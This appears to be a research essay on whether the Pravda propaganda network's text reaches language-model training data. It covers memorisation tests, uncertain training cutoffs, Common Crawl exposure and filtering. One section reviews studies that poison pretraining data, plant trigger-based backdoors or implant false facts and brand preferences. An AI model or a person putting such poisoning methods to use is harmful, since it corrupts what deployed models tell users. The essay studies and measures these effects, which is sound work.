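The clearest case of testing one item on many models concerns "vegetative electron microscopy", a technical-sounding phrase that means nothing. According to *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025), it probably arose from two unrelated errors. Two papers from the 1950s had "vegetative" in one column of text and "electron" in the next, and the digitising software read straight across. Decades later, the phrase appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase.

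To find out which models had learned the nonsense phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original papers to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while two earlier models, GPT-2 and Google's BERT, did not. The 17 most probable completions from a version of GPT-3.5 all contained it. The error persisted in GPT-4o and in Anthropic's Claude 3.5. From what they knew of the models' training data, the researchers identified Common Crawl as the most likely source.

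The test is good evidence that GPT-3 had trained on the phrase, because a model is very unlikely to produce this particular mistake without having seen it. The evidence that the phrase came from Common Crawl is much weaker, because GPT-3 differs from the earlier models in more than that one source. It has 175 billion parameters (weights), over a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2. Since larger models memorise more, as Lesci and colleagues found with Pythia, GPT-2 could have trained on the same pages without retaining the phrase. GPT-3's training data also included large collections of books, and a digitised journal could have entered the data in a similar way. BERT is also a poor comparison because it learned to fill in missing words in the middle of a text rather than to continue one, so completing a snippet is a different task for it.

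The dates do not settle the matter either. The 1950s papers are far older than any of the models, so the comparison depends on when their faulty digital text went online and which crawls collected it. If the text went online before GPT-2's training, the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3 comes from their data or size, not their cutoffs. If it went online afterwards, GPT-2 could not have learned the phrase from those papers. The later models are not independent confirmation, because their developers may have used many of the same pages and the phrase had meanwhile spread to more papers.

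To separate these explanations, the researchers could ask the same models to complete other rare but correctly digitised phrases from journals of the same period. If GPT-2 also failed on those, its size or the general lack of scientific text in its training data would be enough to explain its failure on the nonsense phrase. They could also search successive releases of Common Crawl to see whether the archive contained the nonsense phrase before GPT-3 was trained. Even then, comparing models trained with and without Common Crawl would require similar models whose training data is known.

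### What carries over to propaganda

A researcher can look for similar accidents in a campaign's text. The Pravda network publishes in dozens of languages, and some of its articles may contain mistranslations or misspelt names that appear nowhere else. If an after model reproduces such an error when completing an article, and a before model of similar size does not, the after model has very probably trained on the network's text or a copy of it. This is stronger evidence of exposure than a correct completion of an RT article, because many other websites may have reproduced the RT article.

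Researchers could also adapt the measure of dose from the Codeforces study. Using CheckFirst's list, they could count how many Pravda articles repeat each claim and test whether models repeat the more frequent claims more often. If the campaign had an effect, this relationship should be stronger in the after model than in the before model. Claims that were already common in other Russian media should show a relationship in both models, which helps to separate the network's effect from that of its sources, unless those media also increased their coverage of the same claims after the campaign began. The test would also need many claims. Roberts and colleagues had thousands of problems to detect an effect of a few percentage points on pass rates, and a few dozen claims would be too few to detect an effect of that size.

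Neither method directly measures whether a campaign has changed what a chatbot tells its users. A solution to a programming problem either works or fails, and a model would almost never produce the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" unless it had appeared in the training data. But a chatbot's answer about who is responsible for the war in Ukraine depends on a vast amount of text from every side, and on post-training that often deals specifically with political questions. A campaign might make a pro-Russian answer slightly more likely without leaving a traceable phrase. A model can also memorise an article without presenting its claims as true, so a study has to test separately whether the model learned the campaign's text and whether its answers changed.

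## How well is a model's training cutoff known?

Researchers usually take a model's training cutoff from its developer, but that date can be missing, ambiguous or misleading.

### What developers state

Developers give the cutoff dates for several models on their own pages, including OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, *Claude Fable 5* and *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, which covers older models. Other dates in the table come from *LLMLagBench* and *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which compares the official dates of ten models with its own measurements.

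| Model | Released | Stated cutoff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | June 2026 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 30 April 2026 | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026, but January 2025 for some subjects | Li, Wan and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | None found | Li, Wan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 16 February 2026 | Li, Wan and colleagues |
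| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | January 2026 | Anthropic |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | February 2025 for reliable knowledge, July 2025 for training data | Li, Wan and colleagues |
| GPT-4o (August version) | August 2024 | October 2023 | *LLMLagBench* |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | December 2023 | *LLMLagBench* |
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | August 2023 | Anthropic |

Many models share a cutoff. Anthropic gives June 2026 for all four models in its current line-up, and January 2026 for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. A researcher studying a campaign that began in March 2026 could compare one group with the other, but would learn nothing about the campaign by comparing models within a group.

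Anthropic gives two cutoff dates for Claude Haiku 4.5, one for the period the model knows reliably and a later one for the end of its training data. The later date matters when choosing a before model, because that model should have no campaign text in its training data. An after model should have plenty of it, so the earlier date is safer there. Haiku 4.5 would be a poor choice for either role if the campaign began in April 2025, because that month falls between its two dates.

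A model's training data can also include material collected after its stated cutoff. OpenAI gives 30 April 2026 as GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff, but Li, Wan and colleagues note that the company also gives 6 August 2026, four weeks before the model's release, as the latest collection date for some of the training data. The later data may have gone into post-training, but a model can learn a claim there too. A study of a campaign that began in June 2026 therefore could not safely use Astra as the model trained before the campaign.

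Ideally, developers would date each stage of training. NVIDIA's report on an open model, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), lists pretraining and post-training datasets separately, but the list gives an end date only for a collection of GitHub code, 30 September 2025. Models that one organisation builds on another's are even harder to date. Borealis 2, a Norwegian model, is Google's Gemma 4 with further pretraining and fine-tuning. According to *Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model* (2026), its provider gives no separate cutoff for the fine-tuning data or the newspaper text it was trained on. Gemma 4's cutoff is therefore only the earliest date at which Borealis 2's training data could end.

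Some developers don't publish a cutoff. Li, Wan and colleagues found none for the four Qwen models they tested. *norregel* (2026), a benchmark on Norwegian law, left two local models out of its dated test because their documentation gave no cutoff date.

Researchers often fill such gaps from lists in other papers, but those lists can be wrong. *ORQA* (2026), a benchmark of professional knowledge, gives January 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6, seven months earlier than Anthropic does. Anyone who used that date to study a campaign from spring 2025 would classify Opus 4.6 as trained before the campaign, although its training data could include months of the campaign's text. *ORQA* gives March 2025 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while *ECP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on promoting entertainment content, gives January 2025. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) lists September 2025 as the published cutoff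 of Qwen3.8-27B, but Li, Wan and colleagues found no official date for that model.

Asking a model for its cutoff is no more reliable. *LLMLagBench* reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021 when asked, almost three years before the date OpenAI states.

### What the law requires

Two laws require developers to publish some information about when their training data was collected. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the official template includes the latest date of data collection and the period of any web crawling. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training datasets, including the period in which the data was collected and whether collection is continuing.

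A model is a suitable "before" model if its training data was collected before the campaign began. A late collection date does not show that a model is a good "after" model, because a crawl from 2026 also contains pages written ten years earlier, and the developer may have collected very little in the final months.

Published summaries can also be vague. According to Li, Wan and colleagues, the one for DeepSeek V4.1 dates some material to May 2025 and gives a crawl period of roughly 2024 to 2026. A campaign that began in 2025 would have started within that period, and the summary doesn't show how much of the crawled text predates the campaign. For a before-and-after test, a developer would need to publish the amount of text by month of publication and by stage of training.

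### Measuring the effective cutoff

When a stated cutoff is missing or doubtful, researchers can try to infer a date from the model's behaviour. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) does this separately for each source of text. It defines a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version of that source that the model matches most closely, so a model could have one effective cutoff for Wikipedia and another for a newspaper.

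For Wikipedia, they took about 5,000 of the most frequently edited pages and downloaded a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then calculated each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log p(token))

Here N is the number of tokens, and p(token) is the probability the model assigned to each actual token, given the tokens before it. A model that assigned every token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

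For each month, the researchers discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of perplexity values and averaged the rest. Because perplexities are not comparable between unrelated models, they rescaled each model's monthly averages to run from 0 to 1. They took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff, because a model trained mostly on the March 2020 version of a page should predict that version better than an older or newer one.

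They also checked the results against the training data, where it was public. For each Wikipedia topic, they searched the data for similar documents, kept those that differed from at least one monthly version of the article by less than 20% of their length, and assigned each to the month it resembled most. If the method works, perplexity should be lowest for the months with the most copies in the training data.

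The method worked well for the Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J models, which were trained on a public collection called the Pile. Their perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia text from around March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile. But RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's LLaMA, had its lowest perplexity on text from mid-2019, even though its training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

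Cheng and colleagues found two reasons why a model's effective cutoff can be earlier than its reported one. First, new releases of Common Crawl contain many old pages. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data matched versions from before 2023. Second, deduplication missed copies with trivial differences, such as extra spaces or different citation numbers, so old versions appeared many times while the official 2023 copy mostly appeared once. The Pile had avoided this problem by including its Wikipedia copy three times and using less of Common Crawl. When its developers removed duplicates for another version of Pythia, they also removed those deliberate copies, and the effective cutoff became earlier.

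Old copies of a site's pages can also enter the training data when the site itself is excluded. The developers of FalconRW excluded wikipedia.org, but the model still predicted Wikipedia pages from around January 2020 best, because other websites had copied them. Similarly, blocking the Pravda domains would leave their articles in the training data if other sites carried them.

A model with an early effective cutoff may still have trained on newer text. RedPajama's training data included Wikipedia text from 2023, but it included more from older versions. An early effective cutoff therefore cannot show that a "before" model is free of a campaign's text, but it can indicate that an "after" model may have trained on much less recent text than its stated cutoff suggests.

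Unlike Wikipedia pages, propaganda articles are also usually published once and not revised every month. The researchers' second test is closer to this case because it used news articles, 500 from the *New York Times* for each month between January 2016 and July 2020. Models whose Common Crawl data ended in 2020 became worse at predicting articles from early that year onwards. One could run the same test with Pravda articles grouped by month. In the Wikipedia experiment, 100 pages were enough to reproduce the full result, but 50 were not. The test requires the probability of each token, so it is mostly limited to open models.

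### Newer tests of commercial models

The models in *Dated Data* are now several generations old. In most newer studies, researchers ask models about events with known dates and look for the date after which accuracy falls. This method also works with commercial chatbots.

*LLMLagBench* uses 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, scores each answer from 0 to 2, and uses an algorithm to find sudden changes in the average score. For Claude Sonnet 4, the average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024, close to the stated cutoff of January 2025. At least 13 models from nine companies show a drop in February 2023. The benchmark's developers suggest that Claude Sonnet 4's drop that month may mark a separate stage of training, but a shared cause, such as harder questions from then on, seems more likely than nine companies ending a training stage at once.

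The results also depend on model size. Llama 3.1 has a stated cutoff of December 2023 for both its 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions, but the last drop came in March 2023 for the smaller version and September 2023 for the larger. Smaller models probably retain fewer recent facts, even when they were trained on them. A researcher relying on the measured date might use the smaller Llama as a before model for the German Pravda site, which began publishing in June 2023, even though the model's training data may include six months of the site's articles. Perplexity was less sensitive to size in *Dated Data*, where it was lowest at the same dates for small and large versions of Pythia and LLaMA.

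Li, Wan and colleagues tested models without web search on 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial and economic facts, with 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fitted each model's monthly accuracy with a curve that starts at a high level, declines steadily and then stays at a low level, and took the first month at the low level as the boundary. They repeated this 1,000 times on resampled questions to see how much the boundary moved.

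| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured boundary | Middle 90% of repeated estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 (reliable knowledge) | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
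| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | No overall date | June 2026 | June to July 2026 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | None found | March 2026 | February to June 2026 |

To check that the newer questions were not just harder, the researchers also gave them to four older Qwen2.5 models that could not have known the answers. Astra's accuracy fell by 50.2 percentage points from the first four months of the test period to the last four, while the older models' accuracy fell by only 3.9.

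The two OpenAI models' knowledge extended past their stated cutoffs. The evidence is strong for Astra, because every repeated estimate fell within a month of June. The four-month gap for Sol is much less certain, because fewer than 40% of its repeated estimates did. If OpenAI's stated dates are indeed cautiously early, they can't be relied on to choose a model trained before the campaign.

Even when the two dates match, a model's knowledge may be incomplete before that point. Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before its boundary. The boundary also varied by subject, from March 2026 for questions about market movements to August for economic policy and public affairs. The August date is doubtful because it falls after the stated end of the training data and near the edge of the test period, but the spread still shows that no single date applies to everything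 a model knows.

The estimated cutoff also depends on how it is defined. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) places it at the last quarter in which accuracy stays above the midpoint between its earlier level and chance. When accuracy declines gradually, this rule gives an earlier date than one that waits for accuracy to reach its lowest level. Researchers who combine cutoffs from different studies therefore need to check that the studies used the same rule.

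A model's refusal to discuss a recent event is poor evidence that the event is missing from its training data, because models may decline questions they can answer. When Li, Wan and colleagues added an "I don't know" option to questions from January to September 2026, Astra chose it in 96.4% of its responses. Without that option, it answered 53.8% correctly, about twice the 25% expected from guessing.

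Forecasting questions can also be used to check a model's training cutoff. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) measured models' errors with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome. GPT-5.1's error jumped by about 0.13 at its September 2024 cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its January 2025 cutoff. Harder questions cannot easily explain these jumps, because they came at different dates and human forecasters found questions from before and after the cutoffs about equally difficult.

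### What misdating does to an estimate

Wrong dates put some models in the wrong group. Suppose that a campaign raises the rate at which exposed models repeat its claims by *e* percentage points. Let *m* be the share of supposed after models that were not exposed, and *k* the share of supposed before models that were. The campaign then raises the average of the after group by (1 − *m*) × *e* and that of the before group by *k* × *e*. Subtracting one from the other gives:

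measured difference = (1 − m − k) × e

For example, if four of ten "after" models were not exposed and one of ten "before" models was, *m* is 0.4 and *k* is 0.1. A true effect of 10 points then appears as 5. Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many independent observations. If *m* and *k* add up to 1, the measured effect is zero, and if they add up to more than 1, its sign reverses.

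The formula assumes that the campaign affects all exposed models equally and that the groups do not differ in any other way. A difference-in-differences estimate shrinks by the same factor, because subtracting the comparison narratives does not correct for models placed in the wrong group. The formula can also describe a single pair of models if *m* is the share of the campaign's text missing from the "after" model's data and *k* is the share present in the "before" model's. This requires the effect to grow in proportion to the amount of text. Banaei and colleagues found that this was nearly true in their experiment, but they tested how well models predicted documents, not whether they repeated claims.

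A researcher who knew *m* and *k* could estimate the true effect by dividing the measured difference by (1 − *m* − *k*). Usually, each can only be narrowed to a plausible range. If *m* is between 0.2 and 0.5 and *k* is between 0 and 0.1, a measured difference of 5 points corresponds to a true effect of between 6.25 and 12.5 points. The division enlarges the margin of error by the same factor as the difference, so it cannot make an inconclusive result conclusive.

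Leaving out models whose dates fall close to the start of the campaign is better. Li, Wan and colleagues similarly left a gap when they used their boundaries to study financial forecasts. They compared the months before a model's accuracy began to fall with the months after it had reached the low level, and omitted those in between. For the German Pravda site, this approach would exclude Claude Opus 3, whose training data ends in August 2023 and could include only about two months of articles. A wider gap makes both kinds of misdating less likely, but models further apart in time also tend to differ more in other ways.

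## When does a campaign's text reach training data?

A campaign can change a model through training only after its text enters the data that developers collect, which may happen long after the first article appears. A before-and-after test should therefore sort models by the date when this begins, the exposure date, rather than by the campaign's launch date. If a model's training data ends between the two dates, sorting by launch date would count it as an "after" model even though its developer had almost no campaign text to train it on. Finding no change in that model would not be evidence that the campaign failed.

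Much of the delay occurs because crawlers visit only a small part of the web. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) quotes Common Crawl's main crawl engineer, who denies that the archive contains the entire web and calls the part it covers "very, very small".

By the end of 2024, the Pravda network had published millions of articles across all its languages. But in an April 2026 audit, DFRLab found just 37 articles from the English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024. A year later there were roughly 40,000. DFRLab suggests the archive's crawler had started rating the domain as more valuable. The exposure date for English text from Common Crawl is therefore around November 2024, about 17 months after the "pravda" sites began publishing.

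It is safer to end the before model's training data by the launch date than by the exposure date, because another crawler may have found the site before Common Crawl did. The after model's data should run at least to the exposure date, and preferably later, because the dose (the amount of campaign text available for training) was still growing. For English Pravda articles, the before model's data should end by June 2023 and the after model's should run at least to late 2025.

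### What DFRLab found in Common Crawl

DFRLab searched the archive for material from several campaigns. It also tested whether the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, one of the few very large base models open to the public, could complete some of that material.

| Material | In Common Crawl | Completion by Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda site | 37 articles in November 2024, roughly 40,000 in November 2025 | Too recent to test properly |
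| RT article on biological laboratories | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| News site of Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence operation | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | None |
| Glassbridge news pages | Empty shells in the pages checked | None |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Full text | Almost word for word in one case |

The audit shows that the Pravda network's text has reached an archive that many developers take data from, and that a large model learned other state propaganda from 2023. It contains no direct evidence that any model has learned from a Pravda page, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed.

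The RT article was captured 17 times, but Llama's training data may contain fewer copies because developers usually remove repeated captures of a page. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a corpus whose developers kept the most recent version of each page, and fewer than a fifth of the pages collected around 2020 remained. DFRLab attributes Llama's near-perfect completion to the many captures, but copies of the article on other websites could also explain it.

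Glassbridge's press releases, unlike its news pages, do not depend on JavaScript, so Common Crawl could store their text. Llama almost exactly reproduced a release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War. DFRLab credits its image of that release to PR Newswire, a commercial distribution service, so Llama may have learned the text there rather than from a Glassbridge site.

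### What a completion test can show

In a completion test, the researcher gives a model the beginning of a text and checks whether it produces the rest. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) mostly used passages of 50 tokens. The model received the first 25 tokens, continued by always choosing its most probable next token, and passed if it produced the other 25 exactly. A long passage has so many possible continuations that a model is very unlikely to produce the right one by chance.

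To check this reasoning, Liu and colleagues pretrained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected passages that the models could complete. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages. Some of these had near-copies or overlapping fragments left in the data, and others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

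A successful completion of a hard-to-predict text is thus good evidence that the model trained on that text or something very close to it, but it does not show which website the text came from. Llama also reproduced the phone numbers and addresses of Glassbridge-linked firms, but companies repeat such details in many press releases. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the completion test on a small OLMo 2 model and found that many of the completed texts were software licences and other boilerplate.

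*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing the results with those for similar text that the model cannot have trained on. On Wikipedia articles, OLMo 2 32B correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.5% of passages from its training data and 1.8% of passages from outside it. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore just predictable text. For the RT article, a suitable comparison would be RT articles on the same subject from after December 2023. DFRLab reports no such comparison, but predictability is a much less plausible explanation for a nearly exact copy of an article than for ten correct tokens.

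A failed completion is weaker evidence than a successful one. Models don't memorise everything they train on, and one prompt may not bring out what they have memorised, so Cooper and colleagues warn against treating failure as a sign that the text was absent from the training data. The failed Doppelgänger test therefore doesn't establish DFRLab's conclusion that archiving does not guarantee ingestion by a model, though that conclusion is true in general. Meta may have filtered the pages out, or trained Llama on them without the model retaining their wording. The 10,000 pages are also a total for the whole site, so each article may have had far fewer captures than the single RT article. A researcher studying Doppelgänger could not safely use Llama 3.1 as a before model based on this test.

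### Models audited in early 2025

In March 2025, Meduza reported, citing NewsGuard, that articles from the Pravda network had entered the training data of chatbots including ChatGPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Common Crawl is unlikely to have supplied many of the English-language articles. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o has a stated cutoff of October 2023, and Llama 3.1's data ends in December 2023. Even a developer that used everything Common Crawl had archived by November 2024 would have trained its model on at most 37 articles from the English-language site.

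The models audited in early 2025 were therefore trained on very few of Pravda's English pages from Common Crawl. This makes them poor "after" models for a study of those pages, regardless of when they were released. This is an inference from training cutoffs and page counts, since DFRLab did not examine the chatbots' training data. DFRLab's count also appears to cover only the domain news-pravda.com, so it could be missing English articles that the network published at other addresses.

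Developers also run their own crawlers. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) caution in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that major AI companies' crawlers may differ from Common Crawl in scope and frequency. Some crawlers also run JavaScript, so they would find text on Glassbridge pages that are empty in Common Crawl. A company's crawler may have collected thousands of Pravda articles in 2023 without outsiders knowing.

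The exposure date may also be earlier in other languages. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024 for 306 domains that he associates with the network. He left out English because he lacked the computing capacity. He found almost two million matching documents for 2024 alone. Over the whole period, 34% of the matches were in Ukrainian and another 34% in Slovak.

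These counts probably include many ordinary news articles. Slovakia and Ukraine both have well-known newspapers with "Pravda" in their names, and Brandizzi found about 880,000 documents for 2020, three years before the first "pravda" site that VIGINUM lists. He also found more matches per million documents in the high-quality part of Nemotron, an NVIDIA dataset, than in its low-quality part. This pattern fits newspapers better than propaganda. Brandizzi classifies only 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda. If that share held for 2024, that would be about 53,000 documents, still far more than the 37 English articles. But he identifies them by their similarity to phrases such as "special military operation", so even these may include newspaper reports about the war.

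Finally, a model can learn the network's claims from the state media that the network republishes, such as the RT article that Llama completed, or from people who repeat the claims. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network's domains in Wikipedia's source lists and in Community Notes, which X users add to posts. A study of the network's total influence would also have to establish when the claims appeared in these other sources.

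### How much text survives filtering

Even text in an archive may never reach a model. Graf and colleagues estimated how often this happens to comments that someone leaves on other people's web pages. They posted nothing on live sites. They replaced comments in archived pages with their own text and put the pages through an open processing system, the one behind the Dolma 3 corpus. Their estimate multiplies three rates:

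P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text extracted) × P(page passes filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

The first rate comes from a sample of 181,857 pages, 3.4% of which had comments. The software that turns web pages into plain text kept 71.9% of the inserted comments. Basic rules on length, repetition and similar features then kept 28.8% of the pages, a test for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality score kept 47.1% of the remainder, so 5.5% of the pages passed all three filters.

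Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% exceeds Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. But the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of the finished corpus. The 0.13% also assumes that a campaign could place a comment on every page that has comments. The researchers note that the real figure could be lower because of protections against automated posting, which an archived page does not show. Other developers' filters could raise or lower it.

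The Pravda network owns its websites and does not need other sites' comment sections, so the first rate does not apply to it. The first articles it loses are those that crawlers never collect. Leaving aside the test for English, if the filters treated archived English articles as they treated the comment pages, about 14% (0.288 × 0.471) would survive. That would leave about five of the 37 articles from November 2024 and about 5,400 of the 40,000 from a year later. The actual numbers could be very different because the filters may score news articles differently and some developers exclude the network's domains altogether, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes.

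### How much text changes a model

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that, across languages, a model is more likely to recall a fact that occurs more often in its training data. To measure how a known amount of text affects a model's preferences, Graf and colleagues pretrained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and added text that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. This text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. They then turned the models into assistants by instruction tuning, a form of post-training on example answers, without adding more of the text.

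For each pair of companies, the researchers wrote 60 short texts, used 40 in training and kept 20 for the test. The score is the percentage of test texts for which a model assigned a higher probability to the version favouring the promoted company than to the same text with the names swapped. Models without the added text scored between 51% and 57%. The table gives the increase over such a model of the same size, in percentage points:

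| Model size | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Tuned, 0.001% | Tuned, 0.01% | Tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

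The base models clearly picked up the preference, but instruction tuning removed much of it, especially in the larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the largest about 14%. Tuning also removed the effect of dose. In the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model, a hundred times as much added text made almost no difference. With only 60 test texts, a shift of two or three points may be chance. When the added text had no dialogue labels, making it closer to ordinary prose, tuning reduced the shift in the largest model from 18.2 points to −0.3.

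A commercial chatbot has a far larger base model and much more elaborate post-training, so these figures cannot predict its behaviour. But they suggest that a campaign could noticeably affect a base model and still leave little trace in the post-trained assistant, which is the version an auditor can question.

The base models' results also suggest that the amount of added text mattered more than its share of the training data. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share meant more added text for a larger model. The 65-million-parameter model's score rose by 9.5 points when added text made up 0.01% of its training data, or about 260,000 tokens. The 709-million-parameter model's score rose by 11.1 points with a similar amount, about 284,000 tokens, which was only 0.001% of its training data. With ten times as much added text, the increases were again similar, at 18.6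 and 17.6 points.

### Why a backdoor is a poor guide to belief

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found something similar for backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only when a trigger appears in its input. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added documents to the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. In the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

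DFRLab goes too far in applying this result to propaganda. A trigger phrase is rare, so the model learns little from the rest of its training data about what else could follow it. A false claim about Ukraine has to compete with everything else in that data about Ukraine. The claim must also appear in answers to ordinary questions, whereas the backdoored models behaved normally without the trigger. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents.

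Experiments with false facts suggest that belief is harder to change. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers gave Qwen3-8B further training on 40 false facts. The model's belief rate was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and only 32% with 500, which is twice as many documents per fact as the backdoor needed in total. Belief stayed this low even though the documents were concentrated in further training, rather than being a few pages in a huge corpus.

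Competing text probably explains part of the difference. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models further on only true and false versions of the same facts. When 10% of the statements were false, the models preferred the false answer in 5–9% of cases. At 50% the figure was 27–33%, and at 90% or more it exceeded 55%. Because more false statements always meant fewer true ones, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. But its results fit those on company preferences, where the amount of added text mattered most. Ordinary web pages probably contain little that directly contradicts a claim that Citroën is better than Renault on rural roads.

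Training also does not reliably favour the truth when false and true text are equally common. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the largest of the four main models, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59% of the probability. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, models of all four sizes gave the correct solution only 44–49%. Propaganda that repeats the same story resembles the consistent rule more than random errors, although political claims are very different from mathematical problems.

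The closest experiment to a real campaign used Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson, but police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained a Qwen3.5 model on text that included 100 passages from such posts. The model then asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training, although most of the questions did not mention arson. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the false figure of 183, so an audit that searched for that number would have missed the other eight.

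The passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens, a far higher share than any web campaign is likely to reach. Pravda's 40,000 English articles are at most 0.002% of the roughly two billion items in one Common Crawl release, and they are spread over many claims. DFRLab expects this concentration of propaganda to "almost certainly skew" future models' answers on Russian foreign policy, but these experiments can't support that prediction for the subject as a whole.

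The prediction is more plausible for claims that few other sources discuss. DFRLab notes that non-Russian reporting on the supposed biological laboratories was scarce. The campaign's share of training data could also grow if reliable publishers block crawlers and propagandists don't. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) suggests that uneven blocking may tilt training data towards low-quality or polarised content. Researchers should therefore estimate the dose separately for each claim, counting both the campaign's articles and other text about the same subject.

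## What else changes between two model versions?

Even when a researcher has the dates right and the after model has trained on plenty of campaign text, the two models differ in other ways. Developers change how they build their models, and the rest of the web changes too. Difference-in-differences removes these influences only if they move both sets of narratives equally. Otherwise the estimate is off by:

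error = (change in seeded narratives from other causes) − (change in comparison narratives from other causes)

For example, suppose a developer trains its new assistant to answer questions about Ukraine more carefully. The assistant will repeat fewer false claims about Ukraine but as many health hoaxes as before. If the hoaxes are the comparison narratives, the error is negative and the campaign's effect looks smaller than it was.

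### What a developer changes at once

Google's reports on its open Gemma models, *Gemma 2* (2024) and *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), show how much can change between two generations.

| | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 8 trillion tokens of text | 12 trillion tokens, including images |
| Languages | Mainly English | More text in other languages |
| Vocabulary | 256,000 tokens | 262,000 tokens, better balanced across languages |
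| Filtering | Removes unsafe text, some personal information and test questions | Similar, plus a step that reduces low-quality data |

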